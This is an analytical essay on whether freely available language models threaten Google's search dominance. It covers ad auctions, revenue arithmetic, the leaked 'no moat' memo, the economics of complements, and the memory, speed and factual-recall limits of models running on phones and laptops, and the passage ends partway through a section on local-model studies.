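# Can Google keep its dominance in search once language models make information cheap to get?

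## How does Google earn money from search, and what would make information access a commodity?

Google Search is a general search engine, which answers queries on any subject from an index of the whole web. It is free to use and earns money from advertisers. It still handled about 90 percent of searches in mid-2026, and search advertising revenue rose 19.1 percent on the year in the first quarter, as Stan reported in *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (2026). Advertising of all kinds, including ads on YouTube, supplied 72.5 percent of the $102.3 billion revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the third quarter of 2025, according to *In Google vs LLM battle for search dominance, the consumer will win* (2025), an article from the Swiss business school IMD.

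Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to ask a language model a question instead of using a search engine. Some language models are free to download and run on an ordinary laptop. Whether this threatens Google depends on which part of a search engine's work a language model can do, and on which searches earn Google money.

### From a web page to a results page

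A search engine looks through its web index, a stored and continually refreshed copy of web pages, because searching the live web for each query would take far too long. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work of search into crawling, indexing and serving.

Crawling means finding pages and downloading them. The web has no central register, so Google finds new pages mostly by following links from pages it already has, and partly from lists that site owners submit. A program named Googlebot then downloads the pages, using an algorithm to decide which sites to visit, how often, and how many pages to take from each. It slows down when a site's server returns errors. It also runs each page's code in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their text that way. Googlebot does not crawl pages that require a login or whose owners forbid crawling.

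When Google indexes pages, it analyses their text, images and video, groups those with near-identical content, and picks one from each group to represent the rest. It stores that page with facts such as its language and the country it serves. Many pages never enter the index, some because Google judges their quality too low.

Google's software finds pages in its index that match a query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device. A search for "bicycle repair shops" returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google also improves its ranking with click-and-query data, the record of what people searched for and which results they chose. A search engine with few users collects little of this data.

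Google earns money from search through a separate system that fills the places it reserves for advertisements. It takes no payment for crawling a site more often or ranking it higher.

### What an advertiser pays for a click

Each search triggers auctions for advertising space, with a separate auction for each ad location on the page. An advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. Google uses that bid to calculate a score called Ad Rank, which determines whether and where the ad appears. The score also depends on the ad's estimated quality (how likely people are to click, how relevant the ad is and how useful the linked page is) and on the context of the search, such as the words, place, device and time of day. The advertiser usually pays less than its bid because, according to Google's help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, it pays only what it needs to clear Google's minimum score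 and beat the ad immediately below.

Suppose someone searches for "waterproof hiking boots" and three shops compete for two ad places. In this simplified auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by a quality mark out of ten, and the minimum score is 8. The real calculation includes more factors.

| Shop | Highest bid | Quality | Score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2.00 | 9 | 18 | first | $1.67 |
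| Birch | $2.50 | 6 | 15 | second | $1.74 |
| Cedar | $2.60 | 4 | 10.4 | none | nothing |

Alder has to beat Birch's score of 15. With a quality mark of 9, it needs a bid of 15 ÷ 9, or $1.67 rounded up to the next cent. Birch has to beat Cedar's 10.4, which takes a bid of $1.74. So Alder, the lowest bidder, gets the best place at the lowest price, and Cedar, the highest bidder, gets no place. This suits Google because it earns only when someone clicks, so a high bid on an ad that people ignore brings in no money.

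If Cedar drops out, Birch only has to clear Google's minimum and pays $1.34. If Birch leaves too, Alder pays 89 cents for the same click. The value of Google's ad space depends heavily on having many advertisers who want it.

Google's minimum scores also affect what advertisers pay. In the example on Google's help page, five advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the results and 8 to appear below them. The advertisers with 80 and 50 go on top, those with 30 and 10 go below, and the last one does not appear. The advertiser with 80 pays enough to beat 50, and the one with 30 pays enough to beat 10. The advertisers with 50 and 10 have no eligible rival beneath them in their section, so they pay enough to clear the minimums of 40 and 8.

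The basic design is called a generalized second-price auction. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) showed that bidding what a click is worth to you is not an equilibrium, because some advertiser will generally do better by bidding something else. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks a day and the second place 80, and three equally good ads compete for them. A click is worth $10 to the first advertiser, $8 to the second and $2 to the third. If each bids that amount, the first advertiser takes the top place, pays $8 a click and makes a profit of $200 a day. If it bids $7 instead, it drops to second place, pays $2 a click and makes $640 a day. The price of a click is therefore a poor guide to what the customer is worth, because it also depends on who else is bidding and how.

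### The revenue identity

Four quantities, multiplied together, give Google's search revenue:

revenue = queries × share of queries showing ads × paid clicks per such query × price per click

A paid click is a click on an advertisement, for which the advertiser pays. Take 1,000 queries, of which 20 percent show ads. Let each query with ads produce 0.15 paid clicks on average, at $1.50 each. That makes 200 queries with ads, 30 clicks and $45. Revenue per query, which is advertising income divided by all searches, comes to 4.5 cents. (All of these numbers are invented.)

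This helps in reading claims about Google's decline, though it cannot show what will happen, because it is true by definition. If people take 100 of the 1,000 queries to a chatbot, and all 100 are bits of trivia that never showed an ad, Google loses a tenth of its searches but still earns $45. Revenue per query rises to 5 cents. If instead only 50 queries leave, but all of them are searches for boots and hotels with ads on the page, Google has 150 queries with ads left and earns $33.75. It has then lost 5 percent of its searches and a quarter of its revenue.

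A higher price per click can also hide a fall in clicks. If each query with ads yields 0.12 clicks instead of 0.15, a price of about $1.88 per click brings the total back to $45. Google also can't change each quantity independently. If it puts ads on more queries, and the extra queries come from people with nothing to buy, clicks per query with ads will fall.

### Which queries advertisers want

The usual classification of search queries comes from a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Andrei Broder. People use informational queries to learn something ("how do vaccines work"), navigational queries to reach a particular site (typing a bank's name and clicking the link to the bank), and transactional queries to do something, often to buy ("cheap flights to Lisbon").

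Advertisers want the last kind most because the searcher is about to spend money and hasn't chosen where. Navigational queries are less attractive because the searcher has already chosen, though a company may buy ads on its own name to keep a competitor from taking the top of the page. Most informational queries give advertisers nothing to sell. But the categories overlap. Someone who asks "Is a heat pump worth it" wants information and may spend thousands of dollars within the month. Google could therefore lose much more revenue if an assistant takes over questions about heat pumps than if it takes over questions about vaccines.

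In *Market or Markets?*, Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to record the browsing of 926 US residents from August to December 2020, including 271,062 Google results pages. They classified 7.1 percent of the Google queries as navigational by comparing the words of each query with the address of the next page visited. Earlier studies had put the figure between 10 and 21 percent. Hu and colleagues detected a click on only 38.2 percent of the results pages, so most Google searches in their data led to no click that they could detect, on an ad or anything else, two years before ChatGPT. Any estimate of how much AI has increased searches without clicks should start from that baseline.

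### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It generates an answer from patterns in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, without looking anything up. As a result, its parameters contain nothing newer than the training text, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A local model runs on the user's own phone or computer, so questions need not leave the device. An open-weight model isn't necessarily local, because a company can run one on its own servers and sell access to it. A hosted assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that runs on its provider's servers.

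Retrieval means fetching web pages or other documents when a question is asked, so that the model can base its answer on them. This lets the model give up-to-date answers, and IMD credits it with reducing false ones as well. A local model can also use retrieval. The question stays private if the documents are on the device, but searching the web requires sending a query to someone's index.

Google has built language models into its own search engine. AI Overviews, introduced in May 2024, are AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of search that replaces the list of links with an AI answer. Google began testing it in March 2025 and opened it more widely in the United States that May. Google already places ads in AI Overviews for commercial queries, as product suggestions labeled "sponsored".

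### What a commodity would look like

Commoditising a product means making it so widely available from interchangeable suppliers that its price falls towards cost. Wheat is the standard example, since a miller who dislikes one farmer's price can buy the same grain from another.

The word "commodity" needs some care when applied to search, because users already pay nothing and no language model can undercut that. The price that could fall is the one advertisers pay to reach people as they search. It would fall only if advertisers could reach the same people elsewhere, or if those people stopped searching on Google. Anyone who argues that cheap information will hurt Google has to show how free answers would lead to one of those two results.

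Language models are well on the way to being a commodity, but that does not by itself make current information cheap to get. Perplexity, a company that sells AI-powered search, has built models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek into one product, which would be hard to do if the models were not fairly interchangeable. For the cost of the electricity, a downloaded model can explain why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Finding out whether the pharmacy on the corner is open tonight requires a recently crawled page, and a free model does not cover the cost of crawling billions of pages repeatedly.

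A search index is an economic complement to a language model, so it is worth more when models are cheap or plentiful. If everyone has a capable model and only a few companies have a good index, those companies have the bargaining power. Information access would become a commodity only if several suppliers also offered an up-to-date index, at close to cost, to anyone with a model.

Even if information access became a commodity, people would still have to switch from Google. Google and Microsoft's Bing were both free in 2020 and did much the same job, and Microsoft was rewarding people with gift cards for using Bing. Yet Hu and colleagues found that only 1.8 percent of the 99,248 sessions they recorded on general search engines included both. Nearly three quarters of their participants used Google and never Bing. The data cannot settle whether this was because of quality, habit or defaults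 (the search engines that devices and browsers use unless the user changes them), but they do show that being free and similar was not enough to get most participants to use Bing.

### What "dominance" means

The 90 percent figure is Google's share of queries. Dominance could also mean its share of the money advertisers spend on search, its profit, or its control over which websites people find. These can change separately, as the invented numbers above show for queries and revenue. Profit can also change separately from both, because Google pays other companies to make it the default search engine (a reported $20 billion to Apple in 2022). A rise in those payments would reduce its profit even if its share of queries stayed the same.

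Google's share of queries depends on how the market is defined, which Google and its opponents have disputed for years. When the US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, it defined the market as general search, in which Google competes with Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google replied that every specialised search engine is also a competitor, since people look for flights on Kayak and products on Amazon. Hu and colleagues measured Google's share under both definitions. Among general search engines, Google received 71.8 percent of their participants' queries and Bing 23.8 percent. Google's share was below the familiar 90 percent because they studied only desktop computers in the United States, where Google is weaker than on phones or in Europe.

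Across all websites, the 30 largest search subjects covered 94.1 percent of searches. Google's products took more than half of the searches in 21 of these subjects, though for six of the 21 the margin of error included one half. Some of these leads mean little. In email, for example, Google's share came from people searching their own Gmail, and the method could not count Outlook searches. Amazon led in shopping, eBay in auctions, Zillow in property and Indeed in jobs, all subjects where people come to make a transaction. Google was therefore weakest in some of the places where advertisers would most like to be, and its share of all searches alone overstates its hold on the valuable ones.

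Google's position also looks different when measured by its control over what people find. Hu and colleagues grouped searches less than 30 minutes apart into sessions and found that in 24 of 30 subject areas, more than half of the sessions began on a Google product. In property, Google Search received roughly 20 percent of individual searches, but 57.3 percent of sessions started there. People often started on Google and then did most of their searching on Zillow or a similar site, which gave Google some influence over who reached Zillow.

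These figures are from 2020, and the participants who agreed to install the extension trusted Google slightly more than those who refused. The dispute about boundaries now also involves ChatGPT. According to IMD, Google's share of search fell below 90 percent in the last quarter of 2024, for the first time since 2015, but that figure compares only search engines and doesn't count questions people ask ChatGPT instead of Google.

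## Why might freely available language models break Google's hold on search?

Nobody can count the questions people type into models on their own laptops, and Google's 90 percent share of searches leaves them out. The argument that free models will break Google's position is strongest for these questions.

### The argument, step by step

1. **Many people who search only want an answer.** Someone who types "grams in an ounce" has no use for ten links. The many searches without clicks that Hu and colleagues recorded fit this, though some of those people will have given up or rephrased the query.

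2. **Models good enough to give that answer are free to download.** The best free models are some months behind the best paid ones, but few everyday questions need the best model.

3. **Running one costs little more than electricity.** Suppose a laptop draws an extra 60 watts for the 30 seconds it takes to write an answer. That is half a watt-hour. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

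4. **The question never reaches Google.** Google shows no results page and runs no auction, and it gets no record of what the person wanted.

5. **Google's income and data shrink together.** *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, measures the benefit to users by how often they click on the top results, and finds that it grows as a search engine gains users and pools more data. In reverse, fewer queries mean worse results, which drive more people away.

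6. **No new gatekeeper can form.** Whoever has a copy of the model can run it. Its developer can't raise the price later, put advertisements in the answers or take the copy back. So the advertisers' money that leaves Google doesn't go to a second Google.

The last step separates this argument from the more common prediction that ChatGPT will overtake Google. OpenAI has to pay for servers and has begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT, so if it won, the result might look a lot like Google. Google can also compete with a company by building a better product or paying more to be the default, but those tactics work less well against a model file that millions of people already have.

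The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that lost searches mean lost revenue, since questions like the one about ounces rarely carry advertisements. Losing search data could hurt Google sooner, although Google learned little from searches that ended without a click.

### The "no moat" memo

The best-known early version of the idea is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). It leaked, and in May Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on the site of their consulting firm, SemiAnalysis. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's use of the word, is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

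Sernau was reacting to a few weeks of rapid work on Meta's model LLaMA. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. By 12 March a programmer had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer, though too slowly to be useful. By 18 March another had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook without a graphics chip. Others adapted the model cheaply with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers without changing the original parameters. Researchers at Berkeley spent about $100 on a model called Koala. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala's or had no preference more than half the time.

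Sernau concluded that Google should not expect to catch up, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed. *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed. He told The Verge that he thought the memo was genuine but had not read it in detail. The doubters have been right so far about who would have the best models, since open-weight models have not overtaken closed ones. But Sernau was right that capable models would soon be cheap and run on ordinary machines.

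The memo is about selling access to a model and doesn't mention search or advertising. Nobody pays to use Google Search, so Google can't lose its hold on search because users refuse to pay. Applying the memo to search requires adding the steps about advertisements and data.

Later writers connected AI answers with search. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), another Bruegel paper, describes the web as a two-way messaging system. Users send queries to find pages and products, and sellers send back paid advertisements, targeted using data that users leave behind. Google Search links the two, and AI answers weaken that link. In *The Future of Search* (London Review of Books, 2025), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie also writes that Google's future is far from certain. Neither the memo nor these two pieces makes the whole six-step argument.

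### The case for local models

The best published case for models on people's own machines is a 2025 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, *Small, personalized language models*. Raffel expects that models will soon be "good enough" to help with most tasks, and that after that it won't matter much whether the gap between free and paid models grows or shrinks. Raffel is worried about a few companies controlling AI and capturing the pay of the workers it replaces, and doesn't discuss search, but the central idea applies to search too.

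Raffel's example is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scores about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an index of general ability published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro. (The post is dated June 2025 but discusses models from April 2026, so Raffel must have revised or misdated it.) The speed is partly luck, because a model serving one person is limited mainly by how fast the chip can read from memory, and several consumer machines do that well.

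Raffel acknowledges two obstacles. The first is that users have to work out which models fit on their machine, which compressed version to choose, what software to run it with and how long to let it reason, while ChatGPT users just type in a box. The second is that the supply of new models may not last. Training a strong model is expensive, and the best open-weight ones come from rich companies, many of them Chinese, which may stop giving them away as costs rise. People would keep the copies they had, but those would slowly go out of date.

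John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, calls it a society-wide mistake to deliver AI through big platforms that depend on surveillance and enclosed data (Battelle, 2026, *AI and Society Update*). He prefers a personal AI that works only for its owner. His argument is about what should happen, so it doesn't establish whether many people will go to the trouble of using one.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

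The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of model ability. It found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5.

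How far open models lag depends a good deal on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber skills, both from autumn 2026. Semafor (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One would expect this difference if developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests, so four months is probably slightly too low.

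The gap is not clearly closing either. Epoch AI had measured a lag of about three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the later figure as a slight widening. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

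The strongest open-weight models are generally too big for a laptop, so the argument that people can run a model at home depends on how good the smaller ones are. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, someone with such a card can run a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies were selling at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that no company can keep an advantage for long by offering a fixed level of ability, so it must keep improving its models or win on something else, such as how well they fit with other products.

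Prices are falling even faster than open models are catching up. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

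The 13-fold figure is an average over a handful of tests, and earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, also noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be subsidy. Even so, these numbers suggest that answering an ordinary question is unlikely to stay expensive.

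Falling prices both support and weaken the argument against Google. Writing about closed models in general, the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because closed models are getting cheaper too (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). Someone who asks a hosted model 100 questions a day at $0.0004 each spends 4 cents a day, or about $15 a year, which an occasional modest advertisement could cover. Running a model locally saves almost none of that. Data centres are also about 40 percent more energy-efficient, according to the investor's blog post *Intelligence per watt*, because they process many people's questions together. The remaining reasons to run a model at home are privacy and independence, which matter a lot to some people and very little to others. Meanwhile, Google pays less for every AI Overview it generates.

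### Where the profit goes when models are free

Suppose the models do become a commodity. The main theoretical reply is that the profit then moves to whatever people need alongside them.

The programmer Joel Spolsky gave the idea its usual form in a 2002 blog post, *Strategy Letter V*. A substitute is something people buy instead of a product, as they buy chicken when beef gets expensive. A complement is something they buy along with it, as they buy petrol for a car. When a product's complements get cheaper, demand for the product rises, so a company gains by turning those complements into commodities. Spolsky's main example is Microsoft, which sold its operating system to IBM without giving IBM exclusive rights. Hundreds of other companies then built compatible computers, competition cut their margins, and every cheap computer needed a copy of Microsoft's system.

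Say a buyer will pay $2,000 for a working computer. If the hardware costs $1,800, the maker of the operating system can charge at most $200. If competition brings the price of the hardware down to $1,200, the maker can charge up to $800, as long as nobody else sells an equally good operating system. Otherwise, competition would bring down the price of the operating system too, and the buyer would keep the $800.

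Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. While a product isn't yet good enough for its customers, a company that designs all the parts together has an advantage because it can tune them to each other. Once the product is good enough, customers start to care about price and convenience. Standard connections between the parts appear, and specialised firms can compete to supply each part. In *The Innovator's Solution*, Christensen and Michael Raynor called the result the law of conservation of attractive profits: when profits disappear at one stage of production, the chance to earn them usually opens up at a neighbouring stage. According to *OSBC2004* (2004), published notes on a talk he gave that year, Christensen warned that a firm can't simply move to where the profit is now, because the profit will have gone by the time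 it arrives.

Combining Raffel's and Christensen's arguments leads to the question of what still falls short once the language model is good enough. Candidates include an up-to-date web index, reliable facts about shops and opening hours, and the ability to book or pay for something.

That law doesn't always hold, though. Giving something away pays only if you own something scarce that people use with it. Netscape gave away its browser in the 1990s to sell server software, which didn't do very well. Stability AI paid for the free image generator Stable Diffusion and hoped to sell services around it. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on gwern.net about Spolsky's idea, lists who gained instead, including specialised competitors, cheap cloud providers and hobbyists.

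### Why this could favour Google

Google owns several scarce assets. *Google's nightmare* counts only three general indexes of the web, run by Google, Microsoft's Bing and Brave. Google also has data that no free model comes with. Localogy's *Google Signals that Marc Benioff is Right* argues that once anyone can build a good model, the next barrier is data, and points to Google's maps, foot-traffic records and business listings. Google now requires JavaScript on its results pages, which makes them harder to copy automatically, and the piece reads this as an attempt to protect that data. The piece promotes a firm that sells search marketing to small businesses, so the firm has a reason to tell customers that Google will win, but the piece's list of Google's data is fair.

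Google also gives models away. In April 2026 it released the weights of Gemma 4 31B, with some restrictions on use. This is close to Sernau's 2023 recommendation that Google publish small models and own the platform that others build on, as it already did with Chrome and Android. *Laws of Tech* offers a reason. Companies that sell advertising or hardware release many models, while companies that sell access to models release fewer. The pattern is loose, since OpenAI released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. On this view, free models do more harm to a company that depends on subscriptions than to one that depends on advertising.

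The local model may even arrive as part of a Google product. Chrome now has a model called Gemini Nano built in, which Green (2026) tested on search-marketing tasks in *Using Local (AI) Compute To Reduce Reliance On Frontier Models*. Someone who uses it avoids every step Raffel complains about without leaving Google's browser. Spolsky points out that free software still takes time to set up and learn, and that even small differences put people off switching. He stayed away from a browser he otherwise preferred because one keyboard shortcut was different. So although anyone can run an open model, most people will probably use the one already installed.

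This reply is also incomplete, because the theory of complements helps Google only where a model is a complement to search. For the person asking about grams and ounces, the model is a substitute, and a cheaper substitute takes customers away. The same free model can be a complement for one task and a substitute for another. Even where the model needs Google's index, more demand for the index doesn't necessarily bring more income, because a program that fetches pages for its owner doesn't click on advertisements. To profit, Google would have to charge for access or keep the person inside its own product.

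### Where the two sides disagree on the facts

Both sides can accept that models are getting cheaper and that open models are not far behind. They disagree about questions that evidence can at least partly settle.

- How many searches can a model on an ordinary device answer well, and how many of those carry advertisements? If the answer is "mostly trivia", the loss to Google is small however many people install one.
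- How often does such a model need fresh information from the web, and can it get that from anyone except Google on reasonable terms?
- Are people already searching less on Google? The argument predicts a fall, and by now some sign of it ought to be visible in browsing data.
- When Google gives the answer itself, does it earn less from the page? If it does, free models could hurt Google without anyone leaving, by forcing it to match them.
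- Will people choose a model, or take whichever one comes with their phone and browser? The claim that no gatekeeper can form depends on this more than on anything about the models themselves.
- Who will pay to train the next free model, and the one after that?

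## Which search questions can a model on a personal device answer?

A model on a phone or laptop can explain most things well enough and recall well-known facts. It is unreliable on obscure facts and has no information about events after its training. Most of this follows from the model's size, which depends on what the device can hold.

### Memory, speed and heat

A device has to keep a model in memory while running it. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. Developers usually release parameters at 16 bits each, and people who run models at home often compress them to 4. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. That is half the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro, and the phone's other software needs memory too.

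Compression lowers a model's accuracy, but less than switching to a smaller model does. *Intelligence per watt*, a late-2025 Stanford study with the same name as the investor's blog post cited earlier, reports scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 on a test of graduate-level knowledge. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 54.5 percent at 16 bits and 49 percent when compressed to 4 bits. The 4-billion version scored 48.5 percent at 16 bits, and it takes up slightly more memory than the compressed larger one.

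Speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read from memory. To write each word-piece (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. If it can read 100 GB a second and the model takes up 4 GB, it can produce at most 25 word-pieces a second, which is several times faster than people read. The table applies the same calculation to three of the machines in the Stanford study.

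| Machine | Memory | Reading speed | Limit for a 4 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 15 word-pieces a second |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max chip | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 136 |
| Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 2,000 |

Some models avoid part of this limit by using only a small share of their parameters for each word-piece. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time. At 4 bits per parameter it needs nearly 60 GB of memory, but the chip reads only about 2.6 GB per word-piece, so a Mac with enough memory runs it quickly.

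Phones run language models well below their top speed because they have no fan. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an iPhone 16 Pro wrote the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between essays. The model was tiny, at 1.5 billion parameters, so the phone's limit was about 80 word-pieces a second. It started at about 40 and slowed to 24 as it heated up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10. The 20 essays used 5 percent of the iPhone's battery, so a full charge would be enough for about 400. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that was already warm reached its heat limit after 40 seconds of continuous writing with a model of the same size.

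These tests are harsher than ordinary search use. An answer to a search question might be 200 word-pieces long, a quarter of the length of the iPhone essay, and few people ask 20 questions in a row. Tummalapalli and colleagues rate both phones as suitable for five to ten questions an hour.

Accuracy is the bigger problem on a phone, because a model small enough to run comfortably isn't very accurate. On a sample of the Stanford study's questions, Qwen3 4B at 4 bits got 38 percent right on an iPhone and took 37 seconds per question. On the Mac, it got 44.5 percent right and took 3.5 seconds per question.

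### Why small models reason better than they recall

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares models that fit on a good laptop with the hosted models they had caught up with. Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the firm's general index, matching GPT-5 at its medium setting. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, which deducts marks for wrong answers, Qwen scored −42, GPT-5 scored −10, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Yet on a chart from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the Gemma model's chat rating is 1451, close to the 1455 of Kimi K2.5, which has about thirty times as many parameters.

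In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) explains the difference by separating skills from facts. A model can learn one method for adding numbers and apply it to any pair. But it can't work out that a hacking contest at the University of Science and Technology of China began in 2014, so its parameters have to store that date. Even if a model can guess that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year still takes about nine bits. Li cites earlier research that estimates models can store two to four bits of fact per parameter.

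Li tested 93 open-weight models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On that trend, a model with 30 billion parameters would score about 24 points below one with a trillion.

Li also compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether factual recall was better in newer models of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. If recall had improved as fast as reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

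The link with size comes partly from the method, because Li sorted the questions using six reference models and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The method doesn't explain the flat trend over time, though, and that trend gives more reason to doubt that laptop models will catch up on everything.

Smaller models lose rare facts first. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, 72 percent of the references were fully verified. For the 8-billion version, 30 percent were fully verified and 42 percent could not be confirmed. The papers the smaller model did recall were better known, with a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the large model. A 1-billion version mostly invented references.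 Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different dates.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of 16 models:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, it gives 0.04 and 0.35. The formula accounts for about 60 percent of the variation, so results for individual models can be far from these values. It also covers only academic references, which are much harder to recall than most of what people search for.

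Many of the tests on which small models do well are multiple-choice, which hides part of their weakness. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison on medical questions, developers' larger models beat their smaller ones by 8.7 points on average when the models could see the answer choices, and by 13.4 points when they couldn't. People using a search engine don't supply answer choices. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that small models could almost never name the author of certain books or the founder of certain companies. They still rated the right name above a random wrong one at least half the time, but random guessing would also be right half the time.

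Small models do worse on tests of factual recall than they would on everyday questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a widely used set of 1,000 factual questions, originally chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. A model that scores poorly on them may still be able to convert grams to ounces.

### Giving the model something to read

Retrieval should help small models most, since it supplies facts they lack. Search already narrows the differences among large hosted models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, on a Google benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent of factual questions correctly from memory and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6 percent. On the questions that allowed web search, they scored 83.8 and 73.2 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

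*NanoKnow* (2026) ran a cleaner test on three very small models from an open project called nanochat. It used Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. When the models received a passage containing the answer, the smallest got 2.4 times as many questions right as it did from memory, and the largest got 1.9 times as many. On a second set of questions, the smallest got 4.4 times as many right and the largest 2.6 times.

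*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much worse results for five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On questions they couldn't answer alone, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters still failed 85 to 100 percent of the time when given a passage that definitely contained the answer. Adding a passage also caused models to get 42 to 100 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly wrong.

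The two studies conflict partly because *NanoKnow* averages over all questions and Pandey isolates the hard ones. Pandey's models also come from families released in 2024. If Li is right that better training improves skills but not recall, newer small models should be better at reading a passage, and Pandey's figures may already be too pessimistic. They are still a good reason not to assume that every phone-sized model becomes reliable once it can search.

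Results are better on laptops. *As We May Search* (2026) ran four small models on a MacBook with Apple's M1 chip and gave each one five passages from a collection stored on the same machine. The best model's output contained the right answer for 56 percent of 147 questions from Natural Questions, within four points of OpenAI's hosted gpt-4o-mini. With so few questions, a four-point difference could easily be chance. Also, gpt-4o-mini is a cheap model from 2024, and hosted models have improved a great deal since.

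Reading the passages also takes time. The iPhone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test read its prompt at about 600 word-pieces a second, so five short passages would add two or three seconds. The Samsung took 91 seconds to read a prompt of 258 word-pieces, mainly because of how the software split up the work. Until that was fixed, a phone like the Samsung would be too slow to search the web usefully with a local model.

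### How many real questions do local models handle?

The Stanford study, the largest on this question, tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters at a time. It used 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,000 exam questions, with no follow-ups or web search. The best single local model succeeded on 23.2 percent of questions in 2023, 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025.

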